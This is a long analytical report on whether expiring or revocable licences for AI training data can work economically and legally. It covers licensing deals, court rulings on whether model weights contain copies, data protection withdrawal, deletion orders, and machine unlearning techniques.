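# Time-limited and revocable licences for AI training data: are they economically workable?

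## What it means for a training licence to expire or be revoked

A training licence is permission to use specified data to train an AI model, on stated conditions. Publishers, musicians, video makers and websites sell these licences to AI developers, sometimes for large sums. News Corp has a five-year, $250 million deal with OpenAI, and Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its users' posts. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) surveyed deals struck between 2020 and 2025. It found that buyers in large deals mostly pay a fixed fee for time-limited access to a collection, while the seller keeps ownership and usually remains free to sell to others.

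A model trained on a collection of files still works, and retains what it learned from them, after the developer's access to the files ends. Removing what it learned may require retraining the model from scratch. The meaning of an end date in a training licence therefore depends on what the developer has to do when that date arrives.

### How data gets into a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces from a given input. The weights start out random. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how training changes them. The developer's software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model predicts each token in a passage from the tokens before it, and the software compares the prediction with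 the real text and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. If an article begins "Sow winter barley in late September", training makes the model more likely to predict "September" after "Sow winter barley in late". Repeating this process over an enormous number of passages is called pretraining, and it often takes orders of magnitude more data and computing power than any later stage.

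Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to make the model follow instructions or do a particular job well. The line between the two stages is blurry because training can stop and start again with different data, a different aim or a different company in charge. Apple began training one family of models on bulk web text and moved over several stages to a mixture that included licensed material. After Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further into models of their own. A model built from another model's weights or outputs is called a derived model.

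Training leaves the effect of the text in the weights, and the model can then run without the files. AI companies and publishers dispute how much of the text itself remains. Google told the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, while publishers pointed to models that reproduce articles and lyrics almost word for word. The Office reasoned that if a model can produce a passage that nobody supplied in the prompt, the passage must exist in the weights in some form. Meta cited a study that put one model's memorisation rate at about one percent, which is still a lot of text given a training set of over 200 million documents.

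With retrieval, the system searches a database or the web when a user asks a question and adds the relevant documents to the prompt. The model uses them to write its answer, and its weights don't change. In *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment*, the law firm Sidley compares training data to a textbook that a student has already read, and retrieved data to the facts printed on the exam paper. The student can still take the exam after losing the textbook, but has little to answer without the facts on the paper.

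A dispute between two American legal-research companies illustrates that dependence. Fastcase licensed its case-law database to Alexi, then ended the licence and sued. Alexi asked a federal court for an emergency order to resume the flow of data, contending that it would suffer irreparable harm without Fastcase's updates. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) reports that the court refused on December 18, 2025, because it found the harm too speculative. Ending the licence did not by itself undo any training that had already happened.

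Retrieval is a growing part of the market. Rob Kelly, who keeps a running list of 99 AI licensing deals, told The Media Copilot in *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent. An end date is largely self-enforcing for retrieval, but it is much harder to enforce for training.

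### Expiry, revocation and opt-out

A licence expires when it ends on a date fixed in advance, so the developer can plan its training runs around that date. A licence is revoked when the data owner withdraws it before any fixed date. Some contracts allow this only for a stated cause. Fastcase gave such a cause when it alleged that Alexi had used data licensed for "internal research purposes" to build a competing commercial product. Other contracts might let the owner withdraw without giving a reason. The developer then cannot plan its training runs around the end of the licence, because notice may come halfway through a run or a week after a launch.

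A rights holder who opts out is refusing use of their work to developers who have no licence and might otherwise not need one. European Union law has an exception for text and data mining that lets developers train on copyright works unless the rights holder has expressly opted out. EIP's *Sustainable models*, an article from an intellectual property firm, adds that a German ruling against OpenAI suggests some generative AI training falls outside the exception. Opting out creates no contract, so there are no agreed terms for what happens to models trained earlier.

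In practice, an opt-out can come close to revocation. One contributor to an archive may object after the publisher has licensed all of it. Terms.Law's *AI Training Data Licensing*, a memo by the California lawyer Sergei Tokmakov, has the licensor promise reasonable efforts to honour opt-outs that arrive after the licence date. The developer then loses a few articles while the licence continues for the rest.

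### Five end-of-term rules

An end-of-term rule sets out what the developer must stop doing, delete or rebuild when a licence ends. Five such rules form a ladder from weak to strong, and each includes the ones above it in this list:

1. No new training on the data.
2. Deletion of the stored dataset.
3. No new derived models from any model trained on the data.
4. Removal of the data's influence at the next release, when a clean replacement takes over from the old model.
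5. Immediate withdrawal of the model.

An imaginary publisher owns the sixty-year archive of a farming weekly and licenses it to a developer from the start of 2027 to the end of 2029. The developer uses the archive in pretraining its main model, which goes on sale in 2028. In 2029 it trains a smaller model on the main model's outputs (distillation) and sells it to farmers as a source of advice. The developer plans to replace the main model in autumn 2030.

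If the contract only forbids new training, the developer can still sell both models on January 1, 2030, and they work as well as they did the day before. The developer cannot train the replacement on the archive. That may well be a real loss, since sixty years of crop reports would be as useful to the new model as they were to the old one. But the contract would still allow it to have the old model write a great deal about farming and train the replacement on that text.

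Deletion means wiping the developer's many copies of the data, including the original download, the converted and filtered versions, and the copy on fast storage for the training run. The Copyright Office cites public reporting that major developers often keep datasets for future projects, so a duty to delete them makes the ban on new training harder to break, whether accidentally or secretly. Deletion does not change the two models, and the main model keeps any passages it has memorised. The publisher cannot see the developer's disks, which is why Sidley advises the parties to settle deletion duties and audit rights in advance.

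Under a ban on new derived models, the developer can still sell the main model and the farm adviser, but it cannot fine-tune either of them or train other models on their outputs. It also cannot start the 2030 replacement from the old weights. The ban becomes very hard to enforce once weights are public. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, counted over 6 million downloads of one version of Llama 3 in a month. If a model like that had been trained on the farming archive, the publisher would have to enforce the ban against everyone who downloaded it, even though they never signed the licence.

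Removal at the next release is the first of these terms that stops the developer from selling the main model forever. The autumn 2030 model must be free of the archive's influence, and the developer retires both the main model and the farm adviser when it is released. The developer can meet this requirement by retraining without the archive, or perhaps by unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The publisher waits about nine months after its licence ends, and possibly longer, because the developer decides when the next release happens. If the release slips to 2032, so does the removal, unless the contract sets a final date.

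Immediate withdrawal takes both models off the market on January 1, 2030. All the training data shapes a single set of numbers, the model's weights, so when the licence for one farming weekly ends, customers also lose the main model's translation, programming help and everything else they were paying for. The developer can fall back on an older model that predates the archive, if it has one, or go without one until autumn. The publisher could threaten the developer with a loss far greater than the value its archive added to the model, and a developer that foresaw this in 2027 might have declined the archive.

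### What each side wants from the end date

For contributors, the most obvious attraction of an expiring licence is being paid again. Training deals typically bring a lump sum or a fixed fee over some years, according to Digiday's *WTF is AI 'grounding' licensing*, whereas retrieval can bring recurring revenue. A short training licence is a way to get some recurring revenue from training too. Steve Hasker, the chief executive of Thomson Reuters, said in a talk that the company had sold only its text archive, at the highest price it could get, and had kept the deals short so that they would need renegotiating, according to Tobitt's *Thomson Reuters boss says AI licensing deals only involve archive text*.

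Hasker also said he was nervous about reaching renewal after a leading model has ingested all this information and its owner controls what the audience sees. "What's next?" he asked. The worry is fair, especially for an archive. A news feed is worth renewing because it will carry news the model has not trained on. An archive grows too, but a developer renewing its licence would mostly be paying again for material it has already trained on. A short licence with weak rules on what happens when it ends therefore lets the seller renegotiate soon, but with little bargaining power.

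Contributors also want to be able to renegotiate the price. A commercial executive at a publisher told Digiday that what looks like a good deal today may not be one later, because standards are changing quickly and lawsuits are pending. The Fastcase licence dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and its two parties are now in court over whether its wording covers generative AI. A three-year term would have made them renegotiate in 2024, when both knew what generative AI was.

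Consent matters most to the people who made the work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, argues in *AI Licensing* that authors should decide title by title whether to license, and should be able to withdraw from deals that publishers made without consulting them. Its contract templates, *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses*, treat training and retrieval as separate rights, so that an author can grant one and keep the other. The Guild suggests that authors receive 80 to 90 percent of training income and half of retrieval income. Publishers and authors may want different things from an end date, and the publisher or platform usually keeps the money. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only 7 paid the original creators.

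Developers want the opposite, at least for models they have already trained. Terms.Law points out that once a licence expires, the developer is left with a model trained on data that "it can no longer represent it has rights to". That is awkward to explain to customers and investors, and worse if the training run was expensive and the archive was a tiny part of the data. The memo's preferred structure grants perpetual, worldwide rights to train and to use the resulting models, but limits access to the dataset to a finite period. Under that contract, the developer would at most have to delete the dataset, and would never have to retire a model because a licence ended.

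### A test of workability

In this report, a time-limited or revocable training licence is workable if both sides prefer it to the alternatives after paying for removal, monitoring and bargaining, and if its end date changes what the developer may do.

One alternative is a perpetual sale. Suppose the farming archive is worth $5 million to the developer for ever, but only $4 million for three years followed by removal, and that removal, audits and a second round of bargaining cost $0.5 million. The end date then costs the two sides a total of $1.5 million. It makes sense only if the publisher values getting its archive back at more than that. Otherwise, some perpetual price would leave both better off. A renewal fee does not offset this cost, because it only moves money from one side to the other, and a higher price in 2027 could have done the same. Uncertainty can help justify the end date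 if neither side wants to guess in 2027 what the archive will be worth in 2030. So can an owner's wish to keep the right to refuse later, which some authors would not sell at any price the developer would pay.

Either the developer or the publisher can also choose to keep the archive out of training. A licence is better than exclusion only if the archive's improvement to the model is worth more than the licence costs to run. That condition is hard for a small archive to meet under a strong end-of-term rule.

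The developer's remaining alternative is to use the data without a licence, where that is lawful. American trial courts disagree on when it is. In June 2025 the court in Bartz v. Anthropic held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not, and the case settled for about $1.5 billion. Another court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a competing legal-research tool on Thomson Reuters material. Where the Bartz reasoning applies, a developer can buy a book at the retail price and train on it indefinitely. A licence then has to offer something that buying the book does not, such as material that was never on sale, or the warranties and indemnities that Terms.Law recommends as protection against lawsuits.

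The end date of a licence must change something, and a ban on new training, with or without deletion, does so only if the developer would otherwise have used the archive again. A developer that had finished with the farming weekly by 2029 would lose nothing when the licence ended and would have no reason to pay for a renewal.

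## What contracts and the law say happens to a trained model when the licence ends

In November 2024 HarperCollins became the first of the five biggest American trade publishers to license books for AI training. Publishers Weekly reported that the licence covers selected backlist nonfiction, runs for three years and pays $5,000 a title, which author and publisher split evenly. Authors have to opt in. The buyer agreed to limit how much text its models reproduce word for word, and not to train on pirated content. HarperCollins did not name the buyer, but Bloomberg identified it as Microsoft, citing one anonymous source.

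Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, was glad that HarperCollins was trying, but he had doubts about the three-year term. He suggested it was unclear what would happen afterwards, because AI can't be untrained. Most of his authors were uneasy about the offer, largely because they didn't know who the buyer was.

Working out what an end date is worth requires four terms from the contract: what the buyer may do with the data, for how long, what it must do to its files and models afterwards (which Gottlieb was asking about), and which of its promises still apply after the licence ends. Press reports often give the first two.

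If the three years limit only when the buyer may train, the HarperCollins licence is on the lowest rung of the ladder. A model trained in 2025 can stay on sale in 2028, and the buyer needs a new licence only to train another model on the same books. The limit on word-for-word copying raises the fourth question. Authors will still need that limit in 2028, because the model will still have learned from their books. If the limit expires with the licence, they lose it while the model is still running.

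The three-year term at least lets authors ask for a different price in 2027, which matters because early prices can become standard. The American agents' association reminded its members that this had quickly happened with an early e-book royalty. HarperCollins made the deal by adding to each author's existing contract, and agreed that it was a one-off that created no new right for the publisher, so a second term would presumably need each author's consent again.

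### Where other deals stand on the ladder

HarperCollins's parent company, News Corp, has also sold its journalism. Besides its five-year contract with OpenAI, it has a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of news deals and lawsuits. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, sells content for Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant and earns money based on usage. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. Google describes its first AI deals with publishers as extensions of existing partnerships and doesn't mention licensing.

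Where these deals cover training, their end dates presumably stop new training. A contract needs a further clause to cover stored files or finished models, and payment terms don't reveal whether it has one. Under usage-based payment, for example, a publisher can count how often an assistant fetches its articles, but it's much harder to count how often a model draws on something it learned from them two years earlier. When such a deal ends, the fetching and the payments stop, but the model retains what it learned from the articles.

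Shutterstock, a stock-image company, deals with both expiry and revocation. In 2023 it signed a six-year agreement to supply OpenAI with training data, so that licence will expire. It also pays the photographers and illustrators whose work goes into its datasets, through a contributor fund, and lets them opt out of future datasets. A photographer who opts out in 2027 keeps new pictures out of new deals, but the opt-out doesn't affect models already trained on the old ones. The photographer can therefore revoke permission, but only under the weakest kind of end-of-term rule.

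One deal clearly goes further than the others, and it came out of a lawsuit. When Warner Music settled with the music generator Suno in November 2025, Suno said that it would retire its existing models when it launched licensed ones in 2026. But Suno had trained the old models without a licence, and a rights holder can more easily demand that a company replace its models when it is suing that company than when the company has been paying it for three years.

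Training is also a smaller part of what publishers sell than it used to be. By Rob Kelly's count, given to The Media Copilot, somewhat under half the deals now emphasise training. He thinks the money is moving towards the moment when a user asks a question. Yelp's deal with OpenAI, for instance, includes a button for requesting a quote, so someone searching for a plumber can become a customer. Kelly doesn't expect training deals to disappear, because people keep recording more of the world. A deal that emphasises retrieval may still permit training, so the share of contracts that leave a trained model behind could be higher than his figure suggests.

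The terms that matter most when a licence ends are the hardest to find out. HarperCollins's authors had to decide without knowing the buyer's name. The Fastcase licence is under seal, even though the two companies are disputing its wording in court. OpenAI's $250 million deal with News Corp might let it run its models forever, or only until it has a replacement trained without News Corp's material. Public prices therefore can't show how much less a developer pays for a licence that makes it give something up at the end.

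### A withdrawal clause from music

The most detailed public description of a removal clause is in *The AI “License” That Isn’t*, a checklist from the artists' rights blog The Trichordist that warns musicians what to look out for in contracts from AI music companies. It shows how a right to withdraw can turn out to be nearly worthless, but it names no company and quotes no contract, so it can't show how common these clauses are.

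The clause it describes lets a musician withdraw a catalogue from the training data, but the company only has to retrain its model a limited number of times a year, "say, twice". The wait therefore depends on when the company retrains. Suppose a songwriter withdraws on March 1. If the company retrains in June and December, the songs stay in its model for three months, plus however long the training takes. If it has already retrained in January and February, it need not retrain again until the following January, so the songs stay for at least ten months. A contract that allows two retrainings a year should therefore also set a maximum wait.

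The checklist adds that retraining may not remove the songs, so the definition of retraining matters at least as much as its frequency. A model trained from scratch would be free of the songs if its training data excluded them and anything derived from them. But a contract could use "retraining" to mean a lighter update that starts from the old weights, or it could let the company train the new model on music that the old one generated.

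The second clause is a covenant not to sue, which is a promise never to bring a legal claim against the other side. It can last forever, even after the licence ends. The Trichordist warns of covenants that cover the company and its users both during and after the term. If such a covenant is broad enough, a songwriter who withdrew could not sue a company that failed to retrain its model, even though the contract provides for removal within months. The songwriter may not even be able to enforce a ban on new training.

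Some of these contracts also release the company from all earlier claims. If the company had already trained one model on a musician's songs without permission, the musician would give up any claim over that model by licensing the songs for a second. Signing may also bind a song's other owners, because under American law any co-owner can grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others. One writer's covenant can therefore leave a co-writer with a right to sue that is worth very little.

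### Whether copyright reaches the weights

Suppose the farming weekly's contract set an end date but didn't say what would happen to the model afterwards. The developer trained its model with permission, so the training was lawful. Copyright restricts particular acts, above all copying, so the publisher would have to show that the developer did one of these after January 1, 2030. If the weights contain the publisher's articles, the developer copies those articles every time it installs the model on another server. If the weights contain only patterns learned from the articles, running the model doesn't copy any of the publisher's work.

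Courts in London and Munich gave different answers to this question a week apart in November 2025.

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. Getty Images, a photo agency, accused Stability of training on its pictures without permission, but dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain (Tobitt, 2025). That left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an infringing copy made elsewhere. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected it. According to the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin, she found that the model's weights "are not themselves an infringing copy" and do not store any such copies, because they are purely the product of patterns learned in training.

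GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court found two acts of copying, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when it delivered them to a user. The court held that the European exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself. OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

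The two judgments conflict less than PPC Land, a marketing news site, suggests when it treats them as opposite readings of the same technical question. The Munich court saw lyrics that the model had produced. Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs, as the law firm Burges Salmon points out. With both sides saying the model contained no copies, the British judge naturally found none. A British claimant who could show that a model had memorised an article might do better.

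#### Getty's appeal

Getty argues that a model can be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy, as long as making its weights in Britain would have infringed copyright. The High Court gave permission to appeal in December 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal.

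A win for Getty would do little for a rights holder whose licence has expired, because Getty's argument depends on how the developer made the model, and a developer with a valid licence did not infringe copyright when it made the weights. The law firm CMS, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, describes the models at risk as those trained overseas on copyright works "without authorisation", whereas the farming weekly gave its authorisation.

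A developer that lost in court over an unlicensed model might be able to stop offering downloads and keep running a web version. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, notes that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings the weights into Britain. People who use the web version send their requests to servers abroad, so that version would presumably remain lawful.

#### The order against Suno

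The same Munich court went further on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, which concerned music rather than lyrics. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, Suno accepted that it had trained on the songs at issue and had ripped them from YouTube streams. When GEMA entered the original lyrics, a style and a title, the generator produced recognisable versions of songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young".

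GEMA's evidence had limits. It took 176 identical prompts to get the output it complained about for one song and 124 for another, though the other four needed between 4 and 14. People who doubt that models contain copies argue that the user is responsible for much of the output, having chosen the prompt and supplied part of the answer, and Suno made a similar argument. The court replied that the prompts had not described any melody, harmony or rhythm, so these must have come from the model. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which also discards detail but is still a copy.

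The court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs in its model, offering that model in Germany, and copying the songs for training in the United States. According to PPC Land, each breach can cost up to €250,000, and GEMA can enforce each order before any appeal if it puts up €150,000 as security. The judgment is not final.

Six songs were enough for an order against the model behind Suno, a service with more than a million paying subscribers. The order bans storing the songs, so a filter that blocks them in the output would not satisfy it. Suno would have to make the model unlearn the songs, retrain it, or keep it out of Germany. The last option would immediately cut off German customers.

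An expired licence could lead to the same kind of order if higher courts accept the Munich reasoning. The publisher of the farming weekly would first have to show that the model had memorised particular articles, and the model probably contains no recoverable text from most of the sixty-year archive. According to the judgment, not all models memorise their training data. But a few memorised articles might be enough, since the order would cover the whole model. The developer would answer that both sides knew in 2027 that a trained model lasts longer than three years, so the licence must have included permission to keep running it. Suno could not argue this because it never had a licence. A sentence in the contract saying whether the developer may keep using the weights would settle the point for much less than the cost of a lawsuit.

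#### The European exception after a licence ends

The European Union's highest court may not settle the question of weights in *Like Company v Google*, its first generative AI case, which a Hungarian publisher brought over Google's Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), published on November 3 to advise the court before it rules, treats the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar discusses them anyway and reserves the right to change his mind in later cases.

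The advocate general provisionally takes the view that the exception for text and data mining normally permits training on protected works. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists lawful access as one of the limits, so the exception doesn't cover obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. The opinion doesn't bind the court, but the court often follows its advocates general. The opinion is also hard to reconcile with the Munich judgments, which held that the exception doesn't cover memorisation.

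If the court does follow him, the end of a licence could give a European publisher less than it expects, because the exception applies unless the rights holder has opted out. If a publisher neglected its opt-out while it was being paid, the licence's expiry would end the payments, but the developer could still train on anything it could lawfully read. Even the lowest rung of the ladder therefore depends on an opt-out or an explicit promise in the contract.

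### How free use limits the price

American developers rely on fair use, which the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* accepted in June 2025 for training on lawfully acquired books. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a case about training its Llama models on books. Chhabria stressed that the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, and suggested that others could win with more evidence. The *ROSS* ruling had rejected the fair use defence earlier in 2025.

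Both California judges also refused to count the authors' lost licence fees as harm. They reasoned that nobody owes a fee for training if it is fair use, so an author can't use the lost fee to prove that it isn't. The Copyright Office had argued in a report a month earlier that unlicensed training is harder to defend where developers can readily buy a licence. Each new licensing deal would therefore slightly help the next owner's case on the Copyright Office's view, but not on the judges' view.

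The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected fair use on all four factors. It distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because nobody in those cases had shown outputs that closely resembled the originals. American courts don't have to follow a German reading of American law, but the distinction is a natural one, and it gives developers their own reason to accept limits on word-for-word copying like the one in the HarperCollins deal.

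A developer that can lawfully train without a licence will pay no more than the licence saves it. Imagine a book that is worth $10,000 to a developer. It can buy and scan a copy for $50. Its lawyers see a 5 percent chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost $3,000 for the book, which adds $150. A clean digital file from the publisher would save another $100 of work. The developer should then pay at most $300 for a licence, however useful the book is:

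*highest price = cost of getting a copy + expected legal cost + value of extra services*

If the chance of losing were 50 percent, the highest price would be $1,650. Most of that would reflect legal uncertainty, and a clear ruling in developers' favour would eliminate that part immediately.

An end-of-term rule further lowers the price a developer will pay, because free use carries no such rule. If a licence required removal after three years, and removal cost $200 per book, the developer in the first example would pay at most $100. If removal cost $400, it would refuse the licence even at no charge. A $200 removal cost would reduce the $1,650 to $1,450, which still leaves ample room to bargain. Strong end-of-term rules are therefore most plausible where the law is unclear or restricts free training, and for material that a developer can't simply buy.

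The $3,000 in the example comes from the *Bartz* settlement, which a court approved on July 20, 2026. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that it covers roughly 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. The payment compensates authors for piracy, not for training, so it is a poor guide to the price of a licence. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. If the settlement were a licence, those terms would put it on the second rung of the ladder.

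HarperCollins's $5,000 a title is well above either ceiling in the example. But the publisher made that deal seven months before the two California rulings, when a developer had more reason to fear losing in court. The price of a renewal in 2027 will be a better test, because buyers will know by then how American courts have treated their competitors and will already have a model trained on the books.

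Bartłomiej Biga, an economist at Krakow University of Economics, argues in *The Battle for Data* (2026) that easier access to training data means smaller direct benefits for its owners, and that no set of rules can give both sides the most they could get. Meta paid for the research, and Biga's doubts about whether protecting creators is worth the economic sacrifice suit Meta's interests. But the trade-off itself is hard to dispute, and Britain's creative industries acted on it when they lobbied against a European-style copyright exception because they thought it would weaken their ability to ask for payment.

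An article on the legal site Mondaq reports that the British government no longer prefers a broad copyright exception for AI training with an opt-out, and will wait to see how the licensing market develops. Developers usually still need permission to copy protected works for training in Britain. Unless Getty's appeal changes the law, they can train in a more permissive country and sell the model to British customers. The most a British archive can charge therefore depends partly on foreign courts. The government expects the licensing market to be highly sensitive to other countries' rules.

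### When the developer went beyond the licence

A licensor is in a stronger position if the developer broke the terms during the licence, as Fastcase says Alexi did. Their 2021 licence allowed "internal research purposes" and ruled out any commercial or competing use, according to Proskauer. At the time, Alexi's lawyers reviewed memoranda prepared with the help of a retrieval system. Fastcase alleges that Alexi later used the database to train and run a public research product without asking to change the contract. Alexi denies any breach. It argues that the agreement was never meant to keep the data out of its generative AI product, and that Fastcase knew from their dealings how it worked.

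The outcome matters for the trained model as well as the supply of new cases. If Alexi is right, it trained with permission, and the end of the licence cuts off updates. If Fastcase is right, part of the training was never permitted, and Fastcase can seek remedies for that without having to show that a licence's expiry affects weights already trained under it.

Copyright gives Fastcase little help, because court decisions are in the public domain. Fastcase relies instead on the contract and on trade secret law, and claims that selecting, organising and tagging the decisions took decades and millions of dollars. Many valuable datasets are similar, since nobody owns the facts in a table of crop yields or a log of machine faults. Their owners can't use the Munich reasoning, even if a model has memorised every row, so they depend on what the licensee promised.

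Proskauer advises the two sides to list AI uses one by one instead of relying on words like "research". Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, retrieval, weights, derived data and outputs. A licence with an end date needs to specify what happens to each of these afterwards. A developer might have to delete the files and stop fine-tuning but be allowed to keep the weights. If the licence had only a general clause that "all rights end", a judge would have to guess what the parties intended for each one.

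### Withdrawn consent and personal data

Some archives also contain personal data. A farmer may have written to the weekly in 1994 about a bankruptcy and a sick child, and signed the letter with a full name. The publisher can license the copyright in the letters page, but it can't sign away the farmer's rights over that data.

Under the European Union's data protection law, anyone who has consented to the use of their data can withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was. No contract can remove this right. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, including any training already done, but the company must erase the data if it has no other legal ground for keeping it.

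Whether that duty extends to a model depends, as in Munich, on what the weights contain. Europe's data protection authorities said in a joint opinion in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's data out of it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. So a model that reveals the farmer's story in response to a question about bankruptcies in the village still holds personal data, but if nobody can get the story out, the law doesn't require anything in the model to be erased.

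Few people will withdraw consent, because developers that scrape the web seldom ask for it. These developers usually claim a legitimate interest in the data, which gives people a right to object instead. A developer can resist an objection by showing compelling reasons to continue, but it can't refuse a withdrawal of consent. A company that pays people to record their voices or photograph their fields is much more exposed to withdrawals, since it will often have asked for their consent and know who they are.

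### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have sometimes required a company to destroy the model along with the data. The clearest example is Everalbum, a photo-storage app that built facial recognition from its users' pictures. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had misled people about the feature and had broken a promise to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. A year later, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission, and paid a $1.5 million penalty.

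European authorities have a similar power. Under their 2024 opinion, they can order a developer to erase a model trained unlawfully on personal data if milder measures wouldn't be enough. American copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times requested this for both the GPT models and the training sets in its suit against OpenAI.

The Everalbum case is the closest to a revoked licence, since some users had closed their accounts and expected their photos to be deleted. But the commission acted because the company had deceived people, not because their permission had run out. The models were also specialised, so destroying them removed only Everalbum's facial recognition. A regulator would have to think harder before ordering the destruction of a general model with millions of users because of a tiny part of its training data. A publisher whose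 licence expired has an even weaker case, because the developer did nothing wrong when it trained the model. If the publisher wants the model destroyed when the licence ends, it needs the developer to agree to that when they sign the licence.

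## Ways to take licensed data out of a model

A developer that agrees in 2027 to remove the farming archive from its model by the next release needs a way to do so, and the publisher needs a way to check that it has. Training a new model without the archive certainly works. Blocking certain answers is much cheaper but leaves the old model unchanged. Some designs make removal easy by keeping an owner's data in a separate module or out of the weights, but the developer has to choose one of these designs before training starts.

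### What counts as removal

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) begin *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them received from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, so researchers had to stop using their data. But they had already trained thousands of models on the collection, which raised the question of what it would mean to remove one person's data from those models.

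Their answer compares two procedures. In one, the developer trains on everything and then runs some deletion method. In the other, it trains without the data from the start. Deletion is exact if the two procedures are equally likely to produce any given kind of model:

*Pr(model after deletion is in S) = Pr(model trained without the data is in S), for every set S of possible models*

The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random. The weights start out random and the data arrives in a shuffled order, so two runs on identical data give different models. A weaker version allows some slack, set by two small numbers, ε and δ:

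*Pr(model after deletion is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model trained without the data is in S) + δ*

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. Suppose a model trained without the farming archive has a 2 percent chance of being able to recite a certain paragraph, because other websites quoted it. After exact deletion, the chance is also 2 percent. After approximate deletion with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.001, it could be as high as 2.3 percent.

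Nobody can tell from a finished model alone whether licensed data has been removed. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that the same training data can produce models with different weights, and different data can produce models with the same weights. The evidence is in how the developer made the model, so a publisher that wants proof of removal should ask for access to training records and file lists.

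A model can meet the definition and still know facts that appear in the archive. A model trained without the archive would know when to sow winter barley, for example, because plenty of other sources cover it.

### Full retraining

To retrain, the developer leaves the archive out of the training set and starts again from random weights. It also has to repeat the later stages, because fine-tuning applies to one particular set of weights. The new model automatically meets the definition of exact deletion. It loses whatever the archive contributed, so it may be much worse at answering questions about sheep, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

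Retraining a model without the licensed data guarantees that the new model wasn't trained on that data, but not that its output won't resemble it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer that removes every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from its training set. The new model may still draw something very like Spider-Man, because it generalises from the rest of its training data. A publisher that finds a familiar-looking paragraph in the 2030 model's output therefore can't conclude that the developer cheated.

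An old copy of the model can also undo much of the benefit of removing data. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on several datasets, then started again from the original models and left out a tenth of the data. They gave an attacker the first half of each removed passage and access to both versions. The attack compares the two models' predictions for the next word and amplifies the ways the old model differs from the new one, because those differences come from the removed text.

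On a standard test set called MUSE, the retrained version of the smaller model, Phi-1.5, reproduced the missing half exactly for 0.4 percent of passages. The old version did so for 10.1 percent, and using both versions together raised the rate to 22.4 percent. For the larger model, Llama 2 7B, the rate was 38.4 percent with the old version alone and 43.8 percent with both. Releasing the retrained model therefore made the removed text easier to extract from the old one. These models had memorised far more than a big model would from one pass over an archive during pretraining, so the rates for the farming weekly would probably be much lower. But if a removal clause doesn't cover the old weights, the text can still be extracted from them, and the developer can't prevent this once those weights are public.

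Removal can also affect other contributors. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia text with real email addresses inserted. When they removed some addresses and retrained, the new model output some of the remaining addresses that the old one had not. If the same happens with articles, removing one publisher's work could expose a few passages from a publisher that stayed.

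### Sharded training

Retraining a large model is expensive, so the obvious approach is to retrain less of it. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into shards and trained an independent model on each. The system combines their answers by majority vote. When someone withdraws their data, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the last save that predates the withdrawn data.

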